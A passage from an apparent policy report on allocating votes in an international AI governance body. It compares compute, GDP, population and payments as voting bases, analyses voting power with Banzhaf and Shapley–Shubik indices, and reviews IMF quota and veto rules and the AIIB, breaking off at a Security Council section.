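All this assumes that compute indicates what a state can do with AI, which it does only roughly. Much of the world's AI compute runs recommendation systems, search features and other commercial services, and Epoch AI judges that most of it probably does not go to the leading AI developers. Two states with equal amounts of compute could differ greatly in the systems they can build.

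Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that recent gains in capability had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. As 机器之心 notes, California's and New York's frontier AI laws use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. Kaplan expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any training run above that size.

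Some readers took this as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) suggested that unmonitored compute might soon be enough to train dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the very largest may still have used more. His reply limits what can be concluded about the strongest models, but a voting formula based on compute would still give no credit for the methods behind the gains.

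Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A developer's total compute is therefore a good indicator of how fast it can find better methods, even if the compute used in one training run is a poor indicator of a model's ability. How good an indicator total compute is depends on whether research can advance without more experiments, which Epoch AI considers unsettled.

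The cost of using AI has fallen even faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. The cost per question of scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to market costs. The decline also slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

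If the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year, a state with a hundredth of the leader's compute budget could match the leader's present performance in under two years. The leader would also have improved by then, so shares of compute are still some guide to relative strength. They are a much poorer guide to which states can reach a fixed level of danger, which a body limiting AI needs to know. Such a body will need restraint from a growing number of states that would get very few votes if votes were based on compute.

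Votes could instead depend on measured capability, but different measures rank models differently. After the first stage of training, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (a measure of error in predicting text) than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, because later training had improved o3 in ways the loss does not measure. Rewarding capability with votes would also give states a direct reason to build the systems that a regulatory body exists to limit.

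### Other bases for votes

Money, economic size and population are all easier to count than compute, and none of them gives a state votes for building data centres. Rounded UN and IMF statistics, compared with Epoch AI's estimate, show that these measures divide control very differently.

| Basis | United States | China | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
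| GDP at market exchange rates | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| GDP adjusted for local prices | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Assessed payments to the UN's regular budget | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 79% |

Money paid to the body is the best of these measures for a joint project, which can spend it on whatever it lacks. It also lets a state without chips contribute, and compute can be counted as a payment at an agreed price. In a regulatory body, payments measure very little of what matters. An inspectorate costs almost nothing compared with the industry it inspects, so a compute-rich state could easily pay most of the inspectorate's budget and receive a majority of the votes in return.

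GDP changes slowly, governments already publish it, and it reflects how much a state could contribute, though not whether it does. Whether China or the United States ranks first depends on whether GDP is adjusted for local prices, so states would have to negotiate even this basis. The IMF quota formula uses a blend of adjusted and unadjusted GDP. A GDP basis would also give no extra weight to supply-chain states such as Taiwan, which produces less than 1 percent of world output.

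Allocating votes by population has democratic appeal because it gives people in different countries roughly equal weight. But it would leave the United States with about 4 percent of the votes. The body depends on American participation, and the United States can do well enough outside it to refuse to join. China and India together would hold about 35 percent of the votes, enough to block any decision if the threshold were two thirds.

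Allocating votes by exposure to harm fits the purpose of a regulatory body better than allocating them by any contribution, because it gives votes to those the body exists to protect. But exposure is the hardest basis to measure. A state might be exposed because its workers do jobs that AI can take over, because its infrastructure is easy to attack or because it hosts another country's data centres, and there is no agreed way to add these together. If the danger is a catastrophe that could kill people anywhere, exposure is close to population, and allocating votes by it would meet the same refusal as allocating them by population. But exposed states may not need large vote shares. A right to call for an inspection, or a voting threshold that lets a sizeable group of them block the loosening of a limit, would protect them without anyone having to calculate how exposed each one is.

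## How vote shares turn into voting power

A member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its voting power, which is how often its vote decides the outcome. From 1958 to 1972, the main voting rule in the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers required 12 of 17 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. As Felsenthal and Machover (2003) point out in *A Priori Voting Power*, Luxembourg's vote could never affect a decision under this rule. It would have mattered only if the other five countries had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes.

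Political scientists analyse such bodies as weighted voting games. A weighted voting game consists of a set of members, a number of votes (or weight) for each, and a decision threshold. A coalition here is any set of members that vote yes on a proposal, whether or not they have an alliance. With w for a member's weight and q for the threshold, a coalition S wins if its members' weights add up to at least q:

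Σ wⱼ ≥ q, summing over every member j in S

In a hypothetical AI body with 100 votes, State A has 70, close to the American share of world compute. B has 15, and C, D and E have 5 each. Under a simple majority, A can pass anything alone, and the other four cannot pass anything without it because they have only 30 votes between them. They therefore have no voting power. The result would be the same if A had 51 votes.

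### The Banzhaf index

To measure voting power under other thresholds, one can count how often each member's vote is decisive. The geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of this kind in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at the same idea independently in 1965. The procedure is to list every winning coalition and mark each member whose departure would make it lose. Such a member is critical to that coalition. If ηᵢ is the number of winning coalitions to which member i is critical, its normalised Banzhaf index is its share of all the marks:

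βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σ ηⱼ, summing over every member j

Five members can vote yes or no in 32 ways. At any threshold above 30 votes, the 16 coalitions without A all lose, so we need to check only the 16 that include A. The table groups them by A's partners and lists the critical members at thresholds of 75 and 85.

| Partners voting yes with A | Number of coalitions | Votes in favour | Critical members at 75 | Critical members at 85 |
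|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70 | Proposal fails | Proposal fails |
| B | 1 | 85 | A, B | A, B |
| One of C, D and E | 3 | 75 | A and the partner | Proposal fails |
| Two of C, D and E | 3 | 80 | A | Proposal fails |
| C, D and E | 1 | 85 | A | A, C, D, E |
| B and one of C, D and E | 3 | 90 | A | A, B |
| B and two of C, D and E | 3 | 95 | A | A, B |
| B, C, D and E | 1 | 100 | A | A |

At a threshold of 75, A is critical 15 times and each of the others once. These counts add up to 19, so A's share of the voting power is 15/19 and every other state's is 1/19. B has three times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs only five more votes and any partner can supply them. At a threshold of 85, A needs either B or all three of the small states. A is then critical 9 times, B 7 times and each small state once, which again adds up to 19.

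The same counting at other thresholds gives these results:

| Votes needed | Winning coalitions out of 32 | A's share of power | B's share | Share of each of C, D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 16 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 15 | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 12 | 55% | 18% | 9% |
| 85 | 9 | 47% | 37% | 5% |
| 90 | 7 | 41% | 41% | 6% |
| 95 | 4 | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| 100 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

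Once one member holds more than half the votes, the threshold usually matters more than small changes in the weights. Those changes matter only if they move a coalition across the threshold. Under a simple majority, A would keep complete control even if its votes were cut from 70 to 55. Raising the threshold to 75 would end that control even if A kept all 70 votes.

A higher threshold makes deadlock more likely. The sociologist James Coleman measured a body's power to act by the proportion of all possible coalitions that win. In the five-state body, this proportion falls from 16 in 32 under a simple majority to 9 in 32 at 85 votes and 1 in 32 under unanimity. A double majority, which adds a separate count of member states, can also give the other states power.

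### Power to block and power to pass

Normalised shares are reliable only within a single voting rule, because a member's share can rise simply because others lose power. Felsenthal and Machover therefore recommend Penrose's original measure for comparing rules. It is the probability that a member's vote is decisive if all members vote at random, and with n members it equals ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹. When the rule changes from a threshold of 75 to unanimity, C's share rises from 5 to 20 percent, but its Penrose measure stays at 1/16 while A's falls from 15/16 to 1/16.

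C's position has still changed, because it can now block any proposal. Coleman's division of voting power into two parts shows this change. The power to prevent action is the proportion of winning coalitions that would lose without the member. The power to initiate action is the proportion of failed votes that would have succeeded if the member had changed its vote.

| Votes needed | A: prevent | A: initiate | C: prevent | C: initiate |
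|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 75 | 100% | 88% | 7% | 6% |
| 85 | 100% | 39% | 11% | 4% |
| 100 | 100% | 3% | 100% | 3% |

Member A can block any proposal at every threshold in the table, so a higher threshold reduces only its ability to pass proposals. Whether a high threshold, such as 85 percent, restrains A or protects it depends on what happens when a vote fails. If an AI body starts without limits and needs a vote to impose them, A can remain unrestricted by voting no, and raising the threshold gives it more potential allies in blocking. If the founding treaty already contains limits and loosening them needs a vote, a high threshold stops A from removing them alone.

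### The Shapley–Shubik index

In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all orders of arrival in which it is pivotal, meaning that its votes bring the total up to the threshold. With s for the number of members in S, the Shapley value formula reduces to:

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every coalition S that loses without i and wins when i joins. At a threshold of 75, A is pivotal unless it comes first, which happens in one-fifth of the orders, so its index is 16/20 and each of the others has 1/20. At 85, A has 11/20, B has 6/20 and each small state has 1/20. These figures are close to the Banzhaf shares, though at 85 the index gives A a larger share than Banzhaf does.

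In larger bodies the two indices can differ greatly. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, considers a member with 20 percent of the votes and many small members who share the rest equally. Under a simple majority, the large member's Banzhaf share is 48 percent with 50 small members and 99.9 percent with 300, while its Shapley–Shubik index is 25 percent in both cases. The Banzhaf index treats members as voting by coin toss, so hundreds of small members split almost evenly and the large member nearly always decides the outcome. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that members join in a random order, in which the large member is pivotal only about a quarter of the time.

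The choice of index matters for an AI body with one or two large members and 150 small ones, because it could make the same voting rule look mildly unequal or almost dictatorial. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes, while the Shapley–Shubik index estimates a member's share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. A limit on AI development applies to everyone and leaves no prize for the winning side to divide, so the Banzhaf index suits a regulator better. The prize interpretation fits better where members of a joint project vote on how to divide computing time, but even there, Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can define prize-sharing power consistently.

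A bloc's power can differ from the sum of its members' separate power. If C, D and E always vote together, then at a threshold of 85, A needs either B or the bloc to pass a proposal. The three small states had 3/19 of the power, about 16 percent, when they voted separately, and they have 20 percent as a bloc. B's share drops from 37 to 20 percent because A now has an equally good alternative to it. A gains most, rising from 47 to 60 percent. Small states that form a bloc to counter the largest member can therefore increase that member's power at the expense of the second largest.

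### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose also asked how much voting power each state should have for every citizen to have equal influence. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he proposed his answer in 1946 for the UN General Assembly, which he hoped would become a kind of federal world government.

He assumes that citizens vote within their own state, and that the state's delegate then casts all the state's votes the way the majority went. A citizen's vote matters only if it decides the national result and the state's vote decides the international one. If each of n citizens votes by tossing a fair coin, the probability that one vote decides the national result is about √(2/(πn)). In a country with a hundred times as many people, each citizen is therefore a tenth as likely to be decisive. To compensate, that country needs ten times as much voting power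 in the international body, so voting power should be proportional to the square root of population.

If votes in the five-state body were proportional to population, basing them on the square root of population instead would cut A's share from 70 percent to about 44. B would have about 20 percent and the small states about 12 each. Under a simple majority, A could no longer pass anything alone, and the other four could outvote it if they all agreed. But A's Banzhaf share would still be 64 percent, and each of the others would have 9. At a threshold of two thirds, A would have 48 percent of the power and each of the others 13. These figures are closer to the vote shares, but A would regain its veto and B would still have no more power than a small state.

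Square-root votes need a suitable threshold to produce square-root power. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) puts the best threshold for the EU at 62 percent with 25 member states and 61.5 percent with 27. The press called this proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise. It would have given the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice did, but less than the Treaty of Lisbon. With only five very unequal members, no threshold makes power closely match votes.

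The weak point of the coin-tossing model is its assumption that voters decide independently. The model implies that the typical percentage margin shrinks in proportion to n⁻⁰·⁵, where n is the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested this in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit across the states was n⁻⁰·¹⁶, and margins in other American and European elections also depended only weakly on size. Margins shrink less than the model implies because a recession or a scandal moves millions of voters in the same direction. When Gelman, Katz and Bafumi removed the national swings and shuffled congressional districts at random between states, the exponent was −0.494, close to the −0.5 the model implies.

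Some evidence suggests that a citizen's chance of being decisive is roughly inversely proportional to their country's population, so giving states votes in proportion to population is basically fair. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) instead derives votes in proportion to the square root of population for decisions with a range of possible outcomes, but only if voters' preferences are independent. Citizens of a country whose economy depends on AI firms may well share an interest in how an international body treats those firms, in which case their preferences would not be independent.

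None of this reasoning applies to votes based on compute or money. Penrose's rule compensates people for living in large electorates, and a member's compute or money does not measure the size of its electorate. A body could still take the square root of each member's compute to make votes less unequal, but it would need another reason to choose the square root over, say, the cube root.

### Losing votes and gaining power

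A member can lose votes and gain power. Fischer and Schotter (1978) examined the inevitability of this "paradox of redistribution". In their three-member example, a decision needs more than 70 percent of the votes. The members begin with 55, 35 and 10 percent, and their Banzhaf shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because every decision needs the votes of the largest two and none needs the third's. After a reallocation to 50, 25 and 25 percent, the largest member can pass a decision with either of the others, so its Banzhaf share rises to 3/5.

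The same thing can happen in the AI body. At a threshold of 75, suppose B falls from 15 votes to 14, C rises from 5 to 8, and D and E each fall from 5 to 4. A still has 70 votes and needs five more. B or C can supply them alone, but D and E can now do so only together. B's share of power therefore rises from 1/19 to 3/21 (5 to 14 percent) even though it has lost a vote, because neither D nor E can now replace it alone.

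Fischer and Schotter proved that in any body with at least six members, whatever the weights and threshold, some reallocation of votes will produce the paradox under the Banzhaf index. The weakest of six members has at most 1/6 of the power. Rearranging the other members' votes can always raise its share of power to at least 1/5, even if it is left with very few votes. The same result holds for bodies of at least seven members under the Shapley–Shubik index, and of at least four under either index when decisions require a simple majority.

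This shows that the paradox is always possible, though not that ordinary reforms often cause it. In simulations with six members and a simple majority, about 30 percent of reallocations produced it, but each reallocation replaced the entire distribution of votes at random. Fischer and Schotter cite a real case, an IMF reform in which 38 countries lost vote share and gained Banzhaf power. The Fund was also raising its threshold for important decisions from 80 to 85 percent, so the change in votes was not the only cause. An AI body that regularly recalculated votes from members' compute would need to recalculate their voting power as well, or it might give more power to a state whose share had shrunk.

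### Objections to power indices

Both indices assume that members differ only in how many votes they have. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, objected that this leaves out what governments want and who controls the agenda. The Banzhaf index, for example, gives every coalition equal weight, however unlikely its members are to agree.

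In the five-state body at a threshold of 85, C's vote is decisive with probability 1/16 if every state votes at random. If B always votes with A, the two reach 85 votes whenever they vote yes, and C is never decisive. If B always votes against A, nothing can pass without all three small states, and C is decisive with probability 1/8. C's power could therefore be zero or twice the standard figure of 1/16, depending on how A and B vote relative to each other.

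Control of the agenda can matter just as much. Suppose A wants a weak limit on AI training and B wants a strict one, but both prefer either limit to none. Together they have the 85 votes needed to pass either. If only A may make proposals, it proposes the weak limit, and B accepts because the alternative is no limit. If only B may make proposals, the body adopts the strict limit, even though the votes, the threshold and the voting power indices are the same.

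Felsenthal and Machover reply that the indices are meant to judge a constitution, not to predict particular decisions. They argue that the designers of a voting rule should reason as if behind a veil of ignorance, knowing neither the issues nor the members' preferences, and so should treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. Like equality before the law, equal voting power in this sense does not guarantee equal success. It would make little sense to give a state fewer votes because its present government has many allies. Preferences also change, so over several decades equal likelihood may be the best available estimate.

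Manfred Holler, Mika Widgrén and others had defended the indices as tools for designing institutions under uncertainty. Garrett and Tsebelis replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) that the results depend on how the analyst divides up the possible states of the world. This problem is serious when outcomes lie on a continuous scale, such as the strictness of a limit, but less serious for a yes-or-no vote among five states, where the 32 combinations of votes are a natural way to divide the possibilities. In *Strategic Power Revisited* (2002), Napel and Widgrén accept that independent voting is rare in practice but defend constitutional analysis as a separate task. They propose measuring how far a member can change the outcome under given preferences and procedures, then averaging over whatever remains uncertain. The traditional indices are special cases of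 this method in which almost everything is uncertain.

More recent work avoids choosing a single set of probabilities. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) look for rules under which at least one member gets its way more than half the time, whatever the pattern of preferences. If every pattern is possible, only weighted majority rules without ties pass this test. Unanimity fails because, if four of the five states favour each proposal and the dissenter changes at random, nothing passes and each state gets its way only one time in five. However, the test treats an unwanted decision and an unwanted failure to decide as equally bad. A state that fears a looser safety limit more than delay could reasonably prefer a high threshold.

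How far the constitutional defence applies to an AI body depends on its remit. A body with broad powers over a changing technology will face issues that its founders cannot foresee, so the assumption of ignorance is fairly realistic. If a body's main task is to decide whether to tighten or loosen limits on the largest developers, its founders can already guess how some states will vote. They can still use the indices to find votes that never matter, such as Luxembourg's, but they also need to test the voting rule against the alliances they expect.

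## Weighted votes in the International Monetary Fund

The IMF has weighted its members' votes since 1944, and its published figures show each step from a contribution to a vote. Its 191 members range from Pacific island states with fewer than 1,500 votes each to the United States with about 830,000. Members are represented on the Board of Governors, mostly by finance ministers and central bank governors. The Board holds the Fund's formal powers and normally meets once a year. It delegates most decisions to an Executive Board of 25 directors, which usually meets several times a week, according to the IMF.

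### From quota to votes

Most of a member's votes come from its quota, the sum it commits to the Fund. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit whose value is based on a basket of five currencies. The quota also helps determine how much the member can borrow and sets its share of any new SDRs the Fund issues as reserves. A state that wants a larger quota may therefore want more votes, more access to loans, or both.

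The calculation starts with a formula that the members agreed in 2008:

calculated share = (0.50 Y + 0.30 O + 0.15 V + 0.05 R)^0.95

Each letter stands for the member's share of a world total. Y is a blend of GDP at market exchange rates (60 percent) and GDP adjusted for local prices (40 percent). O is openness, the country's current payments to the rest of the world plus its current receipts from it. V is the variability of its receipts and capital flows, a rough sign of how likely it is to need a loan, and R is its official reserves. A country with 18 percent of world GDP, 10 percent of openness, 10 percent of variability and 20 percent of reserves has a weighted average of 14.5 percent, of which GDP supplies 9 points. The exponent narrows the gaps between countries slightly, so a country whose average is 100 times another's gets a share about 79 times as large. A final scaling makes the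 shares add up to 100 percent.

This result is only a guide for governments, which negotiate the actual quotas starting from the existing ones. Petróczy notes that the calculated and actual shares still differ substantially. Under the formula, China's share would be roughly twice its actual 6.4 percent, and the United States' share would be somewhat below its actual 17.4 percent.

Each member receives one vote for every SDR 100,000 of quota, plus an equal number of basic votes. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (Yaregal, 2026) gives Ethiopia's quota as SDR 300.7 million, which yields 3,007 votes. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes in all, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. They raise its share of votes to 0.09 percent, compared with its 0.06 percent share of quotas. Basic votes make up 98 percent of Nauru's 1,480 votes.

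| Member | Share of quotas | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Germany | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| France | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| United Kingdom | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Italy | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| India | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Ethiopia | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| Burundi | 0.03% | 0.06% |

Basic votes make up 5.5 percent of all votes, compared with 11.3 percent when the IMF began, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Civil society calls for a meaningful quota reform* (2023). Each member's basic votes stayed at 250 while quotas grew, so by the mid-2000s they had shrunk to about 2 percent of the total. The reform package described by the IMF (2008) raised the number of basic votes and protected their share of the total from then on. Restoring the original share would help poor countries only modestly. Petróczy cites a 2006 study by Dennis Leech and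 Robert Leech, which found that the United States would still have far more power than its votes suggest.

### The 70 and 85 percent thresholds

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. Suspending a member's voting rights and some financial decisions, such as setting the interest rate on loans, need 70 percent of all votes. Changes to quotas and new issues of SDRs need 85 percent. Amending the Articles of Agreement, the Fund's founding treaty, needs approval from three fifths of the members, together holding 85 percent of the votes, according to the IMF. Since the 70 and 85 percent thresholds apply to all votes, not just those cast, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

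Only the United States can alone block a decision that requires 85 percent of the votes, because the other 190 members hold 83.5 percent. In the 1970s, when the US share was falling towards 20 percent, the members raised the threshold for the most important decisions from 80 to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto. The United States needs partners to block a decision that requires 70 percent. Together with Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, it holds 32 percent, just enough to block.

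Groups of countries can also reach the 15 percent needed to block a decision. Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy together hold 16.4 percent of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original members of the BRICS group of emerging economies, hold just over 14 percent, and the five countries that joined them in 2024 and 2025 bring the total to nearly 17. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) reports that the group's finance ministers again asked for a stronger voice for emerging economies. A joint veto is of little use for this, because they want to change the distribution of votes and a veto can only preserve it.

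### Constituencies and consensus

Countries are also represented unequally on the Executive Board. Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) lists eight countries that each had their own director, including the United States, China and Japan. The other directors represented groups of countries, called constituencies. Two of these directors together represented 46 sub-Saharan African countries, and the region gained a third director in 2024.

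A director must cast all of a constituency's votes together. Canada, for example, shares a director with Ireland and ten Caribbean states. The constituency has about 3.4 percent of the Fund's votes, and Canada holds about two thirds of them, so in practice Canada can choose the director. If Ireland and the Caribbean states disagree with Canada, their votes still count on Canada's side. Leech and Leech criticised this system for giving small European countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands too much influence because they led their own constituencies.

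Directors seldom vote, however. They usually talk until the chair can announce a consensus. Gu (2025) argues in *Remodel the World Trade Organization* that this works better at the Fund than at the World Trade Organization because it involves one or two dozen people instead of 166 governments. Consensus gives a director with few votes a chance to persuade, and it often produces compromises that no majority would have proposed. But vote totals still matter, as they do in other bodies that decide by consensus. The American director can block any decision that needs 85 percent of the votes without persuading anyone.

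At a meeting in October 2026, the United States helped move the Fund away from the usual term "artificial intelligence" but did not get the replacement it wanted. It pressed other members to accept "super intelligence" in a statement by the chair of the Fund's main steering committee. *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the statement instead referred to "advanced intelligence technologies", in language that all members had agreed. The United States also exerts much of its influence over the Fund's lending without votes, through the Fund's staff and private consultation.

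### What another threshold would change

Petróczy calculated the voting power of all 191 members in the Board of Governors at every whole-number threshold from 50 to 87 percent. The members can form about 3 × 10⁵⁷ coalitions, too many to list, so she used an algorithm that merges coalitions with equivalent effects. She measured power by the normalised Banzhaf index and compared it with vote shares using two sums of absolute differences, the worst ratio for any single member, and the correlation.

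| Member | Share of votes | Share of power at 50% | Share of power at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Ethiopia | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

At a threshold of 50 percent, the United States has about 40 percent more voting power than its share of the votes, and every other member has less than its share. At 85 percent, the United States appears to have no more power than Japan or Germany, although only it can block a decision alone. The power index is a poor guide to the American veto because it treats each member's vote as a coin toss. Random coalitions seldom reach 85 percent, and most that do only just reach it, so losing any member with a few percent of the votes defeats them. Real proposals often have much wider support. If members with 93 percent of the votes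 favour a proposal, it still passes with 86.9 percent when Japan changes sides, but fails with 76.5 percent when the United States does.

It is more informative about ordinary decisions. In three of the comparisons, votes and power match best at a threshold of 58 percent, and in the fourth at 59. At 58 percent, American power would fall to 16.93 percent, very close to the US vote share, and no member's power would differ from its vote share by more than about 3 percent of that share. Decisions would be harder to pass, however, because only 26 percent of all possible coalitions can pass one at 58 percent, compared with about half at 50 percent.

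Petróczy presents this as an easier reform than changing the votes, which states have tied to economic data and past agreements. That may be true when founders are writing the rules of a new body. But the IMF's Articles set its general majority rule, so raising it to 58 percent would need an amendment, which the United States could block. Lowering the 85 percent threshold, the change that would most reduce US power, would also need an amendment.

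### Why vote shares are hard to revise

The Articles require a general review of quotas at least every five years. Other members cannot reduce a state's quota without its consent. They can reduce its share by increasing their own quotas, but any increase requires 85 percent of the votes, so the United States must agree to any reduction in its own share.

According to the IMF, the governors agreed in 2010 to double total quotas from SDR 238.5 billion to 477 billion and give emerging economies a larger part of them. China's vote share would rise from 3.8 to 6.1 percent, while the American share would slip from 16.7 to 16.5 percent, still well above the 15 percent needed to block an 85 percent majority. The quota increases needed the consent of members with only 70 percent of quotas, but the governors had linked them to an amendment on electing the Executive Board. That amendment needed 85 percent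 of the votes and thus the approval of the US Congress. By mid-December 2015, all but 21 members had consented to their increases (IMF 2015). Congress approved the package that month, and it took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the agreement.

The governors agreed to the next increase in December 2023. It would raise every quota by 50 percent and reduce the Fund's borrowing from its members in return. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the United States would keep its veto and no country would gain votes relative to others. The increase takes effect only when members with 85 percent of quotas have consented. By October 2024, 42 members with 36.65 percent had consented. A year later, the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) counted 132 members with 72.78 percent, including China, Japan and Germany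 but not the United States. If every member except the United States consented, the total would reach only 82.6 percent.

The Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline for consent to the quota increase, most recently to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure that approval in October, a month before the deadline.

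Fear of dilution cannot explain much of either delay, since the 2010 reform reduced the United States' share of the votes by only 0.2 percentage points and the 2023 increase leaves it unchanged. When a member with a veto needs its legislature's approval, a reform can stall because the legislature has other priorities or dislikes the organisation. The executive branch can agree to a bargain in good faith and then fail to deliver it.

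The 17th review of quotas is supposed to address a real shift in shares, which would be a harder test. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expect members to see the review as illegitimate if it ends without larger shares for countries such as India and China. They also see American and Japanese reluctance to increase China's role as a main obstacle. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) published principles for the negotiations, named after the Saudi city of Diriyah. These call for shares that better reflect the world economy, protection for the poorest members and no excessive change for any member in a single review. The members have also agreed to work on a new formula, which reopens the argument over what the shares should be based on.

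The United States would keep its veto even if China's vote share doubled to about 12 percent. If everyone else's share shrank in proportion, the United States would still have 15.4 percent, and China could go as high as 14.5 percent before the American share fell to 15. But with 12 percent, China would need only a few allies to block major decisions itself, and it would far surpass Japan, which now has the second-largest share. There would also be little room to increase India's or Brazil's share without ending the American veto.

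### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

In October 2013, while Congress was holding up the 2010 reform, Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed a new lender for roads, power plants and other infrastructure in Asia. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members and planned capital of $100 billion. China subscribed about 30 percent of the capital and received about 26 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as increasing the capital or electing the president, need 75 percent of the votes and the support of two thirds of the members. China can therefore block them alone, as the United States can at the IMF. China's share of the votes has stayed above 25 percent even though the membership has roughly doubled.

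The timing fits the view that China built its own bank because the older lenders gave it too little control. China had about 5.5 percent of the votes in the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States had about 13 percent each. Its share of the World Bank's votes was far below its share of the world economy. The stalled reform at the IMF gave China a good argument that waiting would not help and made the new bank easier to defend to other governments.

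IMF votes can explain only part of China's decision to create the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). The Fund lends to governments in financial trouble, whereas the AIIB finances construction, so the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank are closer comparisons. China also had reasons unrelated to votes. Asia needed more infrastructure than the existing banks were financing, and China had large savings to invest and a construction industry looking for work abroad. No likely reform would have given China as much control over the Fund as it has over the AIIB. The 2010 package offered it 6.1 percent of the votes, and even its full share under the IMF's formula would probably have been too small for a veto.

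China's later conduct does not appear to be that of a state leaving the IMF for a better alternative. It has consented to the 2023 quota increase and provides 8.7 percent of the Fund's main standing credit lines, which carry no votes, although it has only 6.4 percent of quotas. China also accepted the same number of votes as each of its partners in the New Development Bank, which the five original BRICS countries founded at about the same time as the AIIB. Under-representation therefore probably affected when China acted and how much support it found, while its wealth and its aims in Asia better explain why it wanted a bank in which it had a veto.

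Gu describes consensus as standard practice at the AIIB, as at the older banks. The AIIB's directors do not live at its headquarters, which leaves more decisions to the bank's president and managers. China gained a veto over the main decisions, a power that other governments had resented at the IMF.

### If the largest member held most of the votes

At the IMF, the United States can block major decisions but needs other members to pass anything. This mutual need is one reason to seek consensus. It would disappear in an AI body that allocated votes by compute, because the United States hosts about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and could pass any decision that needed 70 percent alone.

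Basic votes would do little to change this unless they made up a much larger share of the total than they do at the IMF. In a body with 191 members, distributing 5.5 percent of the votes equally would reduce the American share from 72 to 68 percent. Basic votes would have to make up about 31 percent of the total to bring the American share below half, and about 78 percent to bring it down to one sixth, its level at the IMF. With that many basic votes, the body would be closer to one state, one vote than to the IMF.

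Growth elsewhere would also take far longer to remove an American veto in a body that weighted votes purely by compute than at the IMF. The United States would lose its veto over IMF decisions that need 85 percent of the vote if the other members' votes grew by about 12 percent while its own stayed the same. In the compute-weighted body, the rest of the world's compute would have to grow more than fourteenfold while American compute stayed the same.

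## Permanent seats and the veto in the UN Security Council

The UN Charter, the treaty that created the United Nations, names five permanent members of the Security Council and gives each a veto. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom now hold these seats. They keep their vetoes however their wealth or power changes, whereas the American veto at the IMF depends on a share of the votes that growth in other countries could in principle erode. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, and its decisions bind all 193 UN members.

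### The Charter's rules

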